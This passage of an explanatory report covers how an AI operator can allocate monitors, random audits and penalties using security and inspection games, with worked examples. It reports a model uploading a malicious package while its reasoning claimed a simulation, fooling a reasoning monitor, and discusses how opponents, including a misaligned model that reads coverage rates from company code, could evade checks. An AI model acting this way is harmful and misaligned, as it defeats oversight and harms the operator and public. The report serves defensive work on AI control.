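Recall can also be much lower on real harm than in tests. If each of two monitors catches 90% of test cases but only half of careful sabotage, the cascade catches 25% of the sabotage. Users can lower recall too by disguising their requests. Kramár and colleagues report that their own techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

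One of the four incidents that Anthropic investigated shows how a model's own reasoning can mislead a monitor. During a security exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested new after-the-fact monitors that read a model's reasoning. They would have caught the other incidents they were tested on but missed this one, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated and conclude that no real harm was occurring. A second monitor that read the same reasoning might not have helped. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour in tests.

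Giving the stages different evidence is therefore safer. For example, the first could read activations, and the second could read the agent's actions and the network log but not the agent's explanations. The results of McKenzie and colleagues support this, since even a weak language model improved on a probe that worked from different information. Two monitors that both judge the content of a conversation would probably miss many of the same hidden instructions.

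In self-assessment, by contrast, the model that did the work also judges it. This is reasonable for detecting misuse by customers, when the model has no part in the plan, but it is weak evidence against misalignment in the model itself. As 凤凰网 points out, a model that had learned to deceive people in its answers could also lie in its assessment. The method can also inherit blind spots from the stronger model that Anthropic used to train it.

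### Random audits of unflagged runs

Without some checks on unflagged runs, an operator never learns what its first monitor misses. It may know that 81 of the runs its people read were bad, but not whether there were 100 bad runs in total or 10,000. An opponent that knew how to keep its score on that monitor low would also run no risk of being caught.

A small random sample gives only a rough estimate of how many bad runs went unflagged. If people audit 40 unflagged runs and find no bad ones, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 7.2% are bad. The first monitor leaves about 950,000 runs unflagged, so up to 68,000 of them could still be bad. In the example, the true number is ten. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 100 are bad, the operator would need to audit about 28,500 runs and find no bad ones.

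These random audits also take reviewers away from flagged runs. The cascade sends people 181 runs, which leaves 19 of the 200 audits free, so setting aside 40 for random audits means 21 flagged runs go unread. If the operator drops these at random, it misses about nine of the 81 bad runs each week, and it can expect the random audits to find almost none. Dropping the flagged runs with the lowest scores instead would reduce the loss.

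Using only the 19 spare audits each week avoids this drawback and gives 988 audits over a year. If all were clean and the rate of bad runs had stayed the same, the upper limit on that rate would fall to about 0.3%, or about 2,900 runs a week.

Small samples are better at finding failures that are common within a limited area than failures that are rare. Suppose 10% of the runs in a new product are harmful in a way that no monitor recognises. Forty random audits of that product would have an almost 99% chance of finding at least one harmful run. If only 1% of runs were harmful, the chance would be about a third.

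The operator can check far more unflagged runs by having the trusted model read some of them too. If it moves 5,000 of the 50,000 weekly checks from medium-scoring runs to random unflagged ones, it catches between one and two fewer bad runs a week, and false alarms stay about the same. When the first monitor works as expected, these checks will find a bad run only about once every 20 weeks. But if a fault in the first monitor let 1,000 bad runs through in a week, the trusted model would read about five of them and almost certainly flag at least one. These checks only find harm that the trusted model can recognise, so the operator still needs some human audits to look for harm that both monitors miss.

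## Randomised checks against an opponent who knows the allocation

A cascade uses most of its expensive checks on runs that look suspicious. An opponent who knows how to look harmless can avoid those checks, and one who knows that the operator never reads a certain kind of work can do harm there. Security games, a branch of game theory, address this by setting coverage rates that limit the expected harm even if the opponent knows the rates. Setting these rates doesn't require an estimate of how often bad runs occur.

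The underlying model is the Stackelberg game, which economists first used to study competition between two firms. One player commits to a strategy, and the other observes it and chooses the best response. In a Stackelberg security game, a defender with limited resources, such as police patrols, commits to a probability of covering each target. An attacker knows these probabilities, but not where the patrols will be on a given day, and attacks the target with the highest expected payoff.

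For the invented operator, each run is a target, each trusted-model check is a resource, and the probabilities are the coverage rates. The attacker is a strategic opponent who plans a single bad run.

### Public rates and secret draws

A fixed schedule fails against an opponent who can learn it. Suppose the operator had only 27,500 trusted-model checks a week, enough for every run on the training clusters and half the runs on production systems. Suppose also that the trusted model recognised every bad run it checked. If the operator checked only the production runs that started in the morning, the opponent could act in the afternoon and do 100 units of harm. If the operator instead picked half the production runs at random, the opponent could expect to do 50 units of harm at any time of day.

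Police at Los Angeles International Airport used to staff one vehicle checkpoint a day in a fixed, repeating order, so an observer could work out which road they would check on any date (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010, *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*). Officers also made some random changes, but people are poor at producing random sequences. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) found in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* that the police never used the same checkpoint two days running, so the previous day's road was always unchecked. In their simulations, an attacker with simple pattern recognition could exploit this habit even if the schedule was otherwise random.

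Randomising helps only while the attacker cannot see the current draw. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) points out that if the attacker could see it, the defender's expected result would be an average of the results of fixed schedules. That average cannot be better than the result of the best fixed schedule. The operator can therefore reveal its coverage rates but must hide which runs it will read. For after-the-fact checks, it can make the draw after the run ends, so nobody can know the result during the run.

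### The linear programme

The simplest version is a zero-sum game, in which the opponent gains exactly what the operator loses. Let cᵢ be the coverage rate in class *i*, Nᵢ the number of runs, hᵢ the harm from one unnoticed bad run, r the recall of the check and M the number of checks. The operator chooses the rates to

minimise v
subject to hᵢ(1 − r cᵢ) ≤ v for every class *i*,
Σᵢ Nᵢ cᵢ ≤ M, and 0 ≤ cᵢ ≤ 1.

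Here v is the most harm the opponent can expect to do with one run. The solution is called minimax because it minimises this maximum. All the conditions are linear, so a computer can solve the problem quickly.

The opponent may want something other than harm to the operator. A thief might prefer source code in the coding sandbox to anything on a training cluster. If gᵢ is the opponent's gain from an unnoticed bad run in class *i*, the operator solves one linear programme for each class *k*:

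minimise hₖ(1 − r cₖ)
subject to gᵢ(1 − r cᵢ) ≤ gₖ(1 − r cₖ) for every class *i*,

with the same budget as before. The condition ensures that class *k* is the opponent's best choice. The operator then uses the solution with the smallest loss. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, use this approach in a model that also includes penalties.

At the solution, several classes are often equally attractive to the opponent. The standard theory makes the favourable assumption that the opponent then picks the one the defender prefers. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) explains that the defender can induce this choice by lowering coverage of that target by a tiny amount. For the Los Angeles airport, Taylor and colleagues found that less favourable assumptions about ties made little difference. In a zero-sum game, how the opponent breaks ties doesn't affect the defender's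 loss, since it is the same for all the tied targets.

### The ORIGAMI procedure

Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*, introduced a faster method called ORIGAMI. It works whenever more coverage of a target helps the defender and hurts the attacker. It keeps one coverage rate per target instead of listing every way of assigning resources. This is enough because the payoffs depend only on whether the defender covers the target under attack. Listing every assignment would be impractical for large problems, since even 10 patrols and 100 targets allow 17 trillion of them.

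With 50,000 perfect checks, the procedure runs as follows for the invented operator.

1. Start with the most attractive class, the training clusters, where an unchecked bad run does 1,000 units of harm.
2. Raise coverage there until the expected harm falls to 100, the level of the next class, production systems. This takes 90% coverage, or 4,500 checks.
3. Raise coverage in both classes until the expected harm falls to 10, the level of sandboxed coding. The rates are now 99% and 90%, and the total is 45,450 checks.
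4. Lowering all three classes to 1, the level of office and chat, would take 184,545 checks, which is more than the operator has. Divide the remaining 4,550 checks among the three classes so that they stay equally attractive.

The last step lowers the expected harm to 9.7 in all three classes. Office and chat needs no checks, because a bad run there does only 1 unit of harm. The table compares this result with the results of simpler rules.

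| Rule | Training clusters | Production | Coding | Office and chat | Worst expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate everywhere | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 950 |
| In proportion to harm, up to 100% | 100% | 66% | 6.6% | 0.7% | 34 |
| Most harmful class first | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10 |
| ORIGAMI | 99.0% | 90.3% | 2.9% | 0% | 9.7 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from ranking the classes by harm, and the optimisation adds only 0.3, because each class is ten times as harmful as the next. If a bad coding run did 80 units of harm, checking the most harmful class first would leave a worst loss of 80, while the minimax rates would leave 64.

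Simple rules also do well in a related game. *When Simple is Near Optimal in Security Games* (Jalota, Ostrovsky and Pavone, 2024) studies an authority that sends a limited number of officers to places where people may break a rule and face a fine. Finding the best allocation is NP-hard, but greedy rules always achieve at least half of the best result. With one extra officer, they do at least as well as the best allocation without that officer. In a case study of parking at Stanford University, the researchers calculated that their rules would raise permit income by more than $300,000 a year, or 2%. Greedy rules can do arbitrarily badly, however, when there are complicated constraints on where officers can go. An AI operator with few such constraints may gain more from buying some extra checks than from perfecting how it allocates them.

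### When the check misses bad runs

As the first section showed, the trusted model has a recall of 80%, so a bad run on the training clusters still does an expected 200 units of harm even when the model reads all 5,000 runs there. ORIGAMI has a stopping rule for this case, because once a target has full coverage, more resources cannot make it less attractive to the opponent.

The remaining 45,000 checks still help against opponents who cannot reach the training clusters. To lower the worst loss, the operator needs to check the training-cluster runs a second time. If the second check also catches 80% of bad runs, and its mistakes are independent of the first check's, the expected harm there falls to 40. The second check uses 5,000 checks, and the other 40,000 are enough to keep the expected harm on production systems at 29. Checking about a quarter of the training-cluster runs a third time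 would bring both figures to about 31.

These numbers depend on the second check catching the runs that the first one misses. If it catches only half of them, the expected harm on the training clusters falls to 100, and if it catches none, the harm stays at 200. A strategic opponent would look for a kind of harm that both checks miss, so average recall in tests may overstate how much the checks would catch. Human audits may miss different things, but 200 of them, spread at random, add almost nothing to a full model reading.

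*PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond* (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012) describes the US Coast Guard's patrol software, which also allows for imperfect checks. In its model, longer patrol activities are more likely to succeed. If a boat visits the same target several times, the software counts only the most effective visit, so repeated checks add nothing. Assuming that the checks fail independently is the opposite extreme. An operator that does not know how far its monitors' mistakes overlap can calculate its worst loss under both assumptions.

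### If the opponent cannot see the rates

When neither side sees the other's strategy in advance, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing only its own strategy. A side's equilibrium strategy can differ from the best strategy for it to commit to. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a leader chooses between *a* and *b*, and a follower between *c* and *d*. Whatever the follower does, *a* gives the leader 1 more than *b*, so without commitment the leader plays *a*, the follower plays *c*, and the leader gets 1. If the leader commits to tossing a coin between *a* and *b*, the follower does equally well with *c* or *d*, and if it picks *d*, the leader gets 2.5 on average.

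In a zero-sum game the two solutions are the same, so the invented operator can use the same rates whether or not the opponent sees them. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the defender's best commitment is also a Nash strategy in many security games that are not zero-sum, provided that a resource able to cover a group of targets can also cover any subset of them. A trusted model meets this condition because it can read part of a batch, but air marshals do not because they have to fly complete round trips.

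In the experiments, exceptions were very rare even without this condition, but they became common when the attacker could hit several targets at once. To choose the best checking rates against such an attacker in a game that is not zero-sum, an operator needs to know whether the attacker can see them.

### Turning rates into schedules

If any resource can cover any target, the defender can achieve any set of coverage rates that fits the budget. Kiekintveld and colleagues prove this for security games in general. The invented operator's easiest method is to draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each run and read the run if the number is below its class's coverage rate. The weekly total would typically differ from 50,000 by about 90 checks, so a small reserve is enough.

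The European auditors' method of picking a random starting point and then selecting at fixed intervals would keep the total almost constant. But it is risky when runs arrive one after another, because an opponent who found out which runs the operator had already read could work out the interval and predict the next selection.

Human schedules have more constraints. Suppose one guard can cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 2 and 3. No schedule can cover targets 1 and 3 half the time each and leave target 2 uncovered. Auditors' shifts, skills and security clearances can similarly restrict which traffic classes can be covered together. The operator then has to optimise over the possible shifts and calculate the resulting coverage rates.

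Random schedules can also look wrong to the people who use them. Coast Guard staff asked Shieh and colleagues why PROTECT had started no patrols at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in 60 days. With one patrol a day and all 24 starting hours equally likely, about two hours should be missing by chance. Changing the schedule to include every hour would have made it more predictable.

### Airports, ports and wildlife parks

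Security forces have used these methods in several places, but evidence about the results is limited. Police at Los Angeles airport began using a program called ARMOR in August 2007 to schedule vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols. According to Jain and colleagues, the checkpoints detected four drug offences in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008. The researchers warn against reading too much into this increase because many other things changed, including a larger budget that allowed the police to run several checkpoints at a time instead of one. Drug offences are also a poor measure of protection against terrorism, which was the program's purpose.

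In simulations for the airport, three dog teams with optimised schedules gave the defender a better result than six teams assigned uniformly at random. The simulations used the program's own assumptions about attackers, so they show the value of optimising only if those assumptions are right. Laboratory experiments provide some independent support. Taylor and colleagues describe a game in which volunteers played attackers trying to take gold guarded by pirates, and were paid according to their success. ARMOR's schedules did better than uniform random ones in every version, from those where the volunteers could not observe the defence to those where they saw it perfectly.

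The US Federal Air Marshal Service started a pilot of a similar program, IRIS, in October 2009. The service evaluated the program internally and decided that it met its requirements, but did not disclose the details. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2016) that the service only partly based its deployments on assessed risk. In *Aviation Security* (2017), the GAO reported that the marshals cost about $800 million a year and that the government had no information on how well they deterred attacks. These findings concern the service as a whole rather than IRIS.

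The Coast Guard has used PROTECT in Boston since April 2011. Before then, its boats made few patrols on one day of the week and many on another. Afterwards this pattern disappeared, and the boats consistently visited the more valuable areas more often. A Coast Guard team playing the attackers judged that deterrence had improved. Crews also reported more illegal activity with no increase in resources, but at about the same time they had received better guidance on how to patrol. The patrol records are good evidence that the boats followed the new schedule, but they do not show whether an attack became less likely.

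Anti-poaching patrols offer the best field tests, though these mostly test predictions of where poachers will go rather than randomised checks. The PAWS system predicts where poachers will set snares and uses a game model to plan patrols. For *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019), researchers asked rangers in Uganda and Cambodia to patrol areas of high, medium and low predicted risk without telling them which was which. In the first trial in Cambodia, rangers found signs of poaching in 14 of 42 high-risk squares, 5 of 40 medium-risk squares and none of 36 low-risk squares.

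The trials strongly support the predictions, but they did not test whether game-based patrols work better than others or whether poaching fell. The rangers in Cambodia removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month, compared with 200 or 300 in a normal month, but the number of rangers had more than doubled since 2016. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) credits the game model with the success of a test in Malaysia, where rangers found many signs of human and animal activity. We can't tell from this what they would have found on ordinary patrols.

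Deterrence is especially hard to measure because nobody can count the attacks that did not happen. Taylor and colleagues add that switching a security system on and off to compare results would be impractical and possibly unethical. An AI operator can at least test detection more thoroughly. It can tell a test team its coverage rates, let the team choose where to place harmless copies of bad runs, and compare different allocations in random order. This would not show how a real opponent chooses.

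### Errors in the harm figures and the coverage rates

The operator can set the minimax rates without knowing what the opponent wants. If the operator's harm figures, recall and coverage rates are correct, the expected loss is at most 9.7 whichever class the opponent chooses, even if the opponent is mistaken about the rates. This is consistent with simulations by Shieh and colleagues, in which adding errors to the attacker's payoffs in a zero-sum game improved the defender's results.

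Errors in the operator's harm figures are more serious. If a bad coding run did 100 units of harm instead of the estimated 10, the minimax rates would leave an expected loss of 97 on coding. An operator that knew the true figure could have lowered the worst loss to 77.

A robust variant uses the highest plausible harm for each class. Suppose the operator thinks a bad coding run does between 10 and 30 units of harm. Planning for 30 gives a worst loss of 27.5. Planning for 10 gives a worst loss of 9.7 if the true figure is 10 and 29.1 if it is 30. The robust plan reduces the worst loss by 1.6 units if the true figure is 30 but increases it by almost 18 if it is 10, so it would be a poor choice here. An operator should make this comparison before adopting a robust plan.

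If the operator faces several kinds of opponent, such as customers and contractors, it can assign each one its own payoffs and a probability. This is a Bayesian Stackelberg game, and ARMOR used one. These games quickly become hard to solve as they grow, and the operator has to estimate how likely each opponent is. The plain minimax rates don't need this estimate because they limit the loss from every kind of opponent who makes one attempt.

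Failing to carry out the planned checks can do much more damage. If a few checks fail unnoticed and coverage of the training clusters drops from 99% to 98%, the worst expected loss roughly doubles, from 9.7 to 19.7. Shieh and colleagues also found in simulations that execution errors hurt a plan designed for a perfectly rational attacker more than one designed for an attacker who makes mistakes. The first plan makes several targets equally attractive, so an error is more likely to leave one of them exposed.

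The invented operator can gain some protection against a lapse in coverage by reading every training-cluster run, which takes only 49 more checks than the minimax plan gives that class. Taking those checks from the other two classes raises the worst loss by less than 0.01. If coverage of the training clusters then slipped by one percentage point, the loss would be 10 instead of 19.7.

### Opponents who make mistakes

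A rational opponent always picks the most attractive class, but real ones may misjudge or choose out of habit. The quantal response model assumes that people choose better options more often, though not always. If gᵢ is the opponent's expected gain in class *i*, the probability of choosing it is

qᵢ = e^(λgᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(λgⱼ).

The number λ measures how carefully the opponent chooses. At λ = 0 the opponent chooses at random, and as λ grows its choices approach perfect rationality.

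Allowing for the opponent's mistakes can change which allocation is better. With perfect checks and λ = 0.1, an opponent who chooses among the four classes does an expected 8.6 units of harm under the minimax rates. If the operator checks the most harmful classes first, expected harm falls to 4.9 units, because the opponent sometimes wastes the attempt on a fully checked class. Against a perfectly rational opponent, this simpler plan allows only 0.3 units more harm than the minimax rates. In this example, an operator with any doubt about the opponent's rationality should therefore prefer the simpler plan.

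PROTECT was the first system to use this model in the field. Its designers asked Coast Guard experts how attackers behave, settled on a range of 0.5 to 4 for λ, and planned for 1.5. In simulations, this plan did better across the range than one designed for a perfectly rational attacker. However, the range came from expert judgement rather than measurements of real attackers. A value of λ for a misaligned AI model would be even harder to justify, because the model might calculate more accurately than people do or make quite different mistakes.

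PAWS learns poachers' behaviour from past patrols, then lowers the value it assigns to patrolling places where its predictions are uncertain. In the researchers' model, patrols found 30% more snares on average with this adjustment. The same adjustment could be dangerous for an AI operator, because a new product would get fewer checks when the operator knew least about it.

### Opponents with many attempts

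The minimax rates assume one bad run, but an opponent who can continue until caught has different incentives. If the operator detects each bad run with probability c, the opponent completes an average of (1 − c)/c bad runs before the first detection. Under the minimax rates with perfect checks, the average harm before detection is about 10 units on the training clusters, 11 on production systems and 330 in sandboxed coding. It has no limit in office and chat, where the operator reads nothing.

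To protect against such an opponent, the operator can instead minimise the largest value of hᵢ(1 − cᵢ)/cᵢ. The rates become 91% on the training clusters, 51% on production systems, 9.5% in coding and 1% in office and chat. The opponent can then expect to do at most 96 units of harm before detection, whichever class it uses. But the worst loss from a single bad run rises from 9.7 to 87.

Neither plan is clearly better. An operator that mainly fears one catastrophic act should use the single-run rates, while one that worries about months of small thefts needs some coverage everywhere. The calculation assumes that detection ends the campaign. If the operator catches a run but cannot tell who was behind it, or if the opponent can open a new account, the harm can continue.

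### Publishing the coverage rates

The case for publishing an audit rule starts from the computer security principle that a system should not depend on keeping its method secret. Blocki and colleagues argue that an audit rule, like a cryptographic algorithm, should work even if everyone knows it. The minimax rates meet this standard for a single bad run. Taylor and colleagues report that television stations and newspapers covered ARMOR, and that experts thought its visibility helped deter attackers.

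When the game is not zero-sum, the defender may gain from commitment only if the attacker knows about it. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) explains that a defender can build a reputation for particular rates, but only if attackers watch long enough before acting. An operator could speed this up by publishing its rates and letting outsiders verify them.

Publishing the rates is harmful if they are poor. With 5% coverage everywhere, an opponent who knows the rates and the harm figures targets the training clusters and does an expected 950 units of harm, compared with 264 for one who picks a class at random. Publishing the minimax rates would also show a patient opponent that nobody reads office and chat. These are reasons to fix the allocation before publishing it, and keeping it secret gives some protection until then.

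Security forces have usually published their methods but kept the numbers secret. The Coast Guard let researchers show how its patrols in Boston changed, but only with the number of visits blurred. An AI operator could go slightly further and publish a minimum rate for each class, while keeping secret the actual rates, the random draws and the known blind spots of its monitors. It should still plan as if the opponent knew the rates, because contractors and employees may learn them at work, and an AI model with access to the company's code could read them in it.

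## Audits meant to deter

The minimax rates limit the harm an opponent can do, but they assume that the opponent will act. If the operator penalises the misconduct it finds, even a low audit rate can make misconduct unprofitable, so an audit programme that deters misconduct may catch almost nobody.

### The deterrence threshold

Suppose a person gains g from a bad run that goes unnoticed. The operator detects the run with probability d and then imposes a penalty F. If detection also takes away the gain, the person can expect (1 − d)g − dF. This is negative when

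d > g / (g + F).

Sometimes the person keeps the gain, for example when a customer has already read a forbidden answer. The expected payoff is then g − dF, and the threshold is

d > g / F.

*Timely inspection and deterrence* uses the same criterion, under which inspections deter a violation if the violator can expect a worse outcome from it than from behaving legally. The operator divides the threshold by the recall to find the coverage it needs.

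Suppose that one of the invented operator's customers would lose 50 times as much from a closed account as it would gain from a forbidden answer. To deter that customer, the chance of detection has to exceed 2%. If a trusted model recognises 80% of the bad runs it checks, it has to check 2.5% of all runs, which means 20,000 checks a week in office and chat and 3,750 in sandboxed coding. The operator's budget covers both. If the loss were only ten times the gain, office and chat alone would need 100,000 checks a week, twice the whole budget.

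At a recall of 80%, even with full coverage, the penalty must be more than 1.25 times the gain to deter someone who keeps the gain when caught. Audits therefore cannot deter a thief who expects to sell a stolen model for more than the operator or a court could take away.

False alarms weaken deterrence because they make honest behaviour risky too. If the operator penalises every flag, the calculation has to use the recall minus the false-positive rate in place of the recall. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this weakens deterrence only slightly, but 20,000 checks a week would flag about 200 harmless runs. Having a person confirm each flag before any penalty would use up all the human audits.

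### Inspectors with a fixed number of visits

The theory of inspection games began with arms control. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) studies an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons from an assembly line or tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance. In *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), the inspector wants to deter illegal activity and, if it happens anyway, to detect it as soon and with as high a probability as possible.

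An inspector with a limited number of visits has a problem that the threshold leaves out, because the other side can count the visits. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves a general version of Dresher's game. In the simplest case, the inspector has one visit to use in n days, and the inspectee plans one violation. A successful violation earns 1, and an inspection on the same day always catches it and costs the inspectee b. While the visit is unused, the inspector should use it today with probability

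1 / (n + b),

where n is the number of days left, including today. On the last day an unused visit is certain to take place.

The table applies this to a contractor who works for five days and can see whether the audit has happened yet.

| Penalty b | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Contractor's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 20% | 25% | 33% | 100% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 6.7% | 7.1% | 7.7% | 8.3% | 100% | 0.27 |

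No penalty reduces the contractor's expected gain to zero, because the audit may happen early and leave the rest of the week unaudited. If the contractor could not see whether the audit had taken place, the operator could choose the day at random. The chance of detection would then be 20% every day, and any penalty above four times the gain would deter the contractor. An operator with a weekly audit budget should therefore hide how much of it is left, as well as which runs it has chosen to audit.

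Von Stengel also allows several violations with different rewards, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material, the last of which completes a bomb. The best inspection probabilities stay the same if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward. The inspector usually can't find out how many violations it has missed, but it does not need to know this to choose those probabilities.

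The results depend on whether the inspector can commit to its schedule. Without commitment, both sides act at random, because if nobody broke the rules, the inspector would prefer to save its effort, and breaking them would become worthwhile again. When the inspector commits in advance to the same inspection probabilities, the inspectee follows the rules as long as visits remain. Companies may find this commitment hard to keep, because successful deterrence leaves auditors with nothing to find and makes their budget look wasted.

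### Choosing the penalty as well as the audit rate

A larger penalty allows a lower audit rate. Audit games include a cost of punishment, which limits how much an organisation can save by auditing less and punishing more harshly. Blocki and colleagues' main example is a hospital whose employees may look at patients' records without permission. The hospital chooses the probability of auditing each access and a single level of punishment. Harsh punishment creates a fearful workplace and lowers productivity, whether or not the hospital catches anyone.

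The best audit rate and penalty depend on how much penalties cost the operator. As a simplified example, suppose perfect audits of a whole class would cost 10,000 units a week, an offender gains 1 unit and keeps it even if caught, and each unit of penalty costs the operator a units. The operator chooses the audit rate d and penalty F that minimise 10,000d + aF, while keeping the expected penalty, dF, at 1 or just above. If a is 1, the best plan is a 1% audit rate and a penalty of 100, for a total cost of 200. If a is 100, it is a 10% audit rate and a penalty of 10, for a total cost of 2,000.

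Real audit games have many targets. For any fixed punishment, a linear programme like those in the previous section gives the best audit rates. Choosing the punishment as well is harder because it is multiplied by the audit rates. The result may improve, worsen and improve again as punishment rises, so a search that stops at the first peak can miss the best plan. A simple remedy is to try many levels of punishment and keep the plan with the best result.

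Auditors may also be unable to replace one another. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) considers managers who audit only their own staff, and specialists who look only for financial or only for privacy violations. If only a few auditors can check a set of targets, the audit probabilities in that set cannot add up to more than the number of audits they can do. Suppose only some of the invented operator's reviewers have clearance for the training clusters, and together they can read 50 runs a week. Coverage there cannot exceed 1%, even though the whole team could reach 4%. If audits are perfect and an offender keeps the gain even when caught, the penalty needed to deter rises from 25 to 100 times the gain. The model also allows a different punishment for each target, so an organisation could punish more heavily where it has few qualified auditors.

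### When many people can lie at once

Many systems give people more if they make stronger claims about themselves. For example, an AI company might give looser limits to customers who say they do security research. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies such claims. Its example is a US benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets, where the agency can check only some applications.

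Each person in the model has a true type and reports a type, which may be false. Report k brings a payment, and the organisation audits it with probability pₖ. An audit always reveals a lie, and the liar pays a penalty that depends on the report. A false report k is therefore worth

payment(k) − pₖ · penalty(k).

The organisation first announces its audit probabilities. Several patterns of behaviour may then be stable, meaning that nobody could do better by changing only their own report. Das and colleagues judge the policy by the stable pattern that is worst for the organisation, which is a stricter test than asking whether honesty is one of the stable patterns.

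Let u be the value of the most profitable lie. Everyone whose honest payment is above u tells the truth, and everyone whose honest payment is below u tells one of the lies worth u. Raising the audit rate on any other lie changes nothing, so the organisation has to watch the most profitable ones.

In an example with two types, half the people are of each type and an audit costs 1. An honest low report pays 1, a high report pays 2, and the penalty for a false high report caught by an audit is 4. If p is the audit rate on high reports, a person of the low type lies when 2 − 4p is more than 1, so the rate must exceed 25% to deter lying. Auditing low reports is useless, since nobody gains by making a false one.

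| Audit rate on high reports | What people of the low type do | Organisation's payoff per person |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | Lie | 0.24 |
| 25% | Either | 0.25 in the worst case |
| 26% | Tell the truth | 1.87 |
| 30% | Tell the truth | 1.85 |

The payoff jumps once the audit rate passes 25% and then falls slowly. No rate is exactly optimal, because any rate above 25% is slightly worse than one a little closer to it. The operator should leave a margin, since auditing at 30% instead of 26% lowers the payoff by only 0.02 per person, while falling one point short lowers it by more than 1.6.

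When the number of audits is fixed, each additional liar also lowers the other liars' chance of being audited. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the organisation can make 200 audits. If everyone is honest, 500 of them report being the high type, the audit rate for those reports is 40%, and lying is not worthwhile. If everyone claims to be the high type, the rate falls to 20% and lying becomes worthwhile. Das and colleagues prove that with 250 audits or fewer, universal lying is stable under every possible policy. The best the organisation can do is use all its audits on the high reports and collect the penalties. An audit budget that seems large enough when people are honest may therefore fail to deter lying after a wave of abuse.

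Full honesty isn't always worth its price. In a simulation with three types, when most people really were of the highest type, the best policy let everyone claim it, because checking so many true claims would have cost too much. Higher penalties reduce the cost of honesty. Doubling the penalty in the two-type example lowers the necessary audit rate to 12.5%. Das and colleagues assume that audits never make mistakes, and they leave noisy or partial checks to future work. If auditors missed 10% of lies, the original threshold would rise from 25% to about 28%. (The paper also gives a method for learning good audit rates when the mix of types is unknown.)

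### Raising the audit rate after suspicion

A penalty that deters a provider from cheating once may not deter it when it can cheat every day. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) analyses services in which outside providers run language models for paying users. A provider can save money by secretly running a cheaper model. To discourage this, the service requires a deposit from the provider, repeats some of its work and takes part of the deposit if the results disagree.

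Suppose the deposit is 100, the service checks 5% of rounds, and each detection costs the provider 20% of the remaining deposit. The expected penalty for cheating in one round is 1. If cheating also saves 1, the provider initially gains nothing on average by cheating. The first detection lowers the deposit to 80 and the expected penalty to 0.8, while cheating still saves 1. From then on, cheating is profitable, and each further detection makes it more profitable.

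Let δ be the weight the provider gives to the next round relative to the current one. It is below 1 mainly because the provider may leave the system. To make constant cheating unprofitable, the initial expected penalty must be at least

saving × (1 + δcα / (1 − δ)),

where c is the audit rate and α the share of the deposit lost at each detection. In the example, the deposit must be at least 119 if δ is 0.95 and 199 if δ is 0.99. Shang and colleagues calculate that three existing systems pass the single-round test but leave cheats a profit of roughly 1.5% to 8%.

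Taking the whole deposit at the first detection would solve the problem, but one false alarm would then ruin an honest provider. Shang and colleagues instead combine three measures. The share of the deposit at risk rises with bad evidence, the deposit remains at risk for some time after a provider asks to leave, and the audit rate follows a suspicion score:

audit rate = baseline rate + β × suspicion score.

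The score is a running average of warning signs such as unusual word probabilities, changes in response time and disagreement with other providers. β sets how strongly the audit rate responds to this score. With δ at 0.95, the required baseline audit rate is 37% when β is 0, 14.5% when β is 0.5, and almost zero when β is 1. An honest provider has a score near zero, so the service normally audits it at close to the baseline rate.

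These rates come from a deliberately difficult setting with a very small deposit. With deposits as large as those in real systems, the trade-off largely disappears because the other measures already deter cheating. The saving also depends on the warning signs. In tests on nine pairs of open models, the combined signal rose as the provider used the cheaper model more often. A provider that could imitate the expected model on every sign would be audited only at the baseline rate, so an AI operator that increases audits when it suspects cheating still needs some random checks.

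### Agents that learn from fines

The calculations so far assume that people compare the outcomes and choose the better one. AI agents in training change their behaviour in small steps and may never reach the better outcome. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) studies this problem in teams of agents that can report one another. The attack on Hugging Face partly prompted the work. In that attack, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. METR found no agent in the transcripts it reviewed that had tried to alert a human.

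In their game, the team earns a reward for each completed task, and any agent that witnesses a task can stop it by reporting it. The team therefore loses the reward when an agent reports an unsafe task. An auditor checks agents at random and fines those that stayed silent about unsafe work.

How fines are divided between agents can determine whether they learn to report. Suppose two agents witness an unsafe task that would earn their team a reward of 1. If each faces an expected fine of 0.6 for silence, the team does better when both report, for a total of 0, than when both stay silent, for a loss of 0.2. But if only one starts to report, the team gives up 1 in reward and saves only 0.6 in fines, so training in small steps leads both agents back to silence. If the auditor instead divides the same total into expected fines of 1.1 for the first agent and 0.1 for the second, the first learns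 to report whatever the second does. The task then earns nothing, so even the small fine is enough for the second agent to learn to report.

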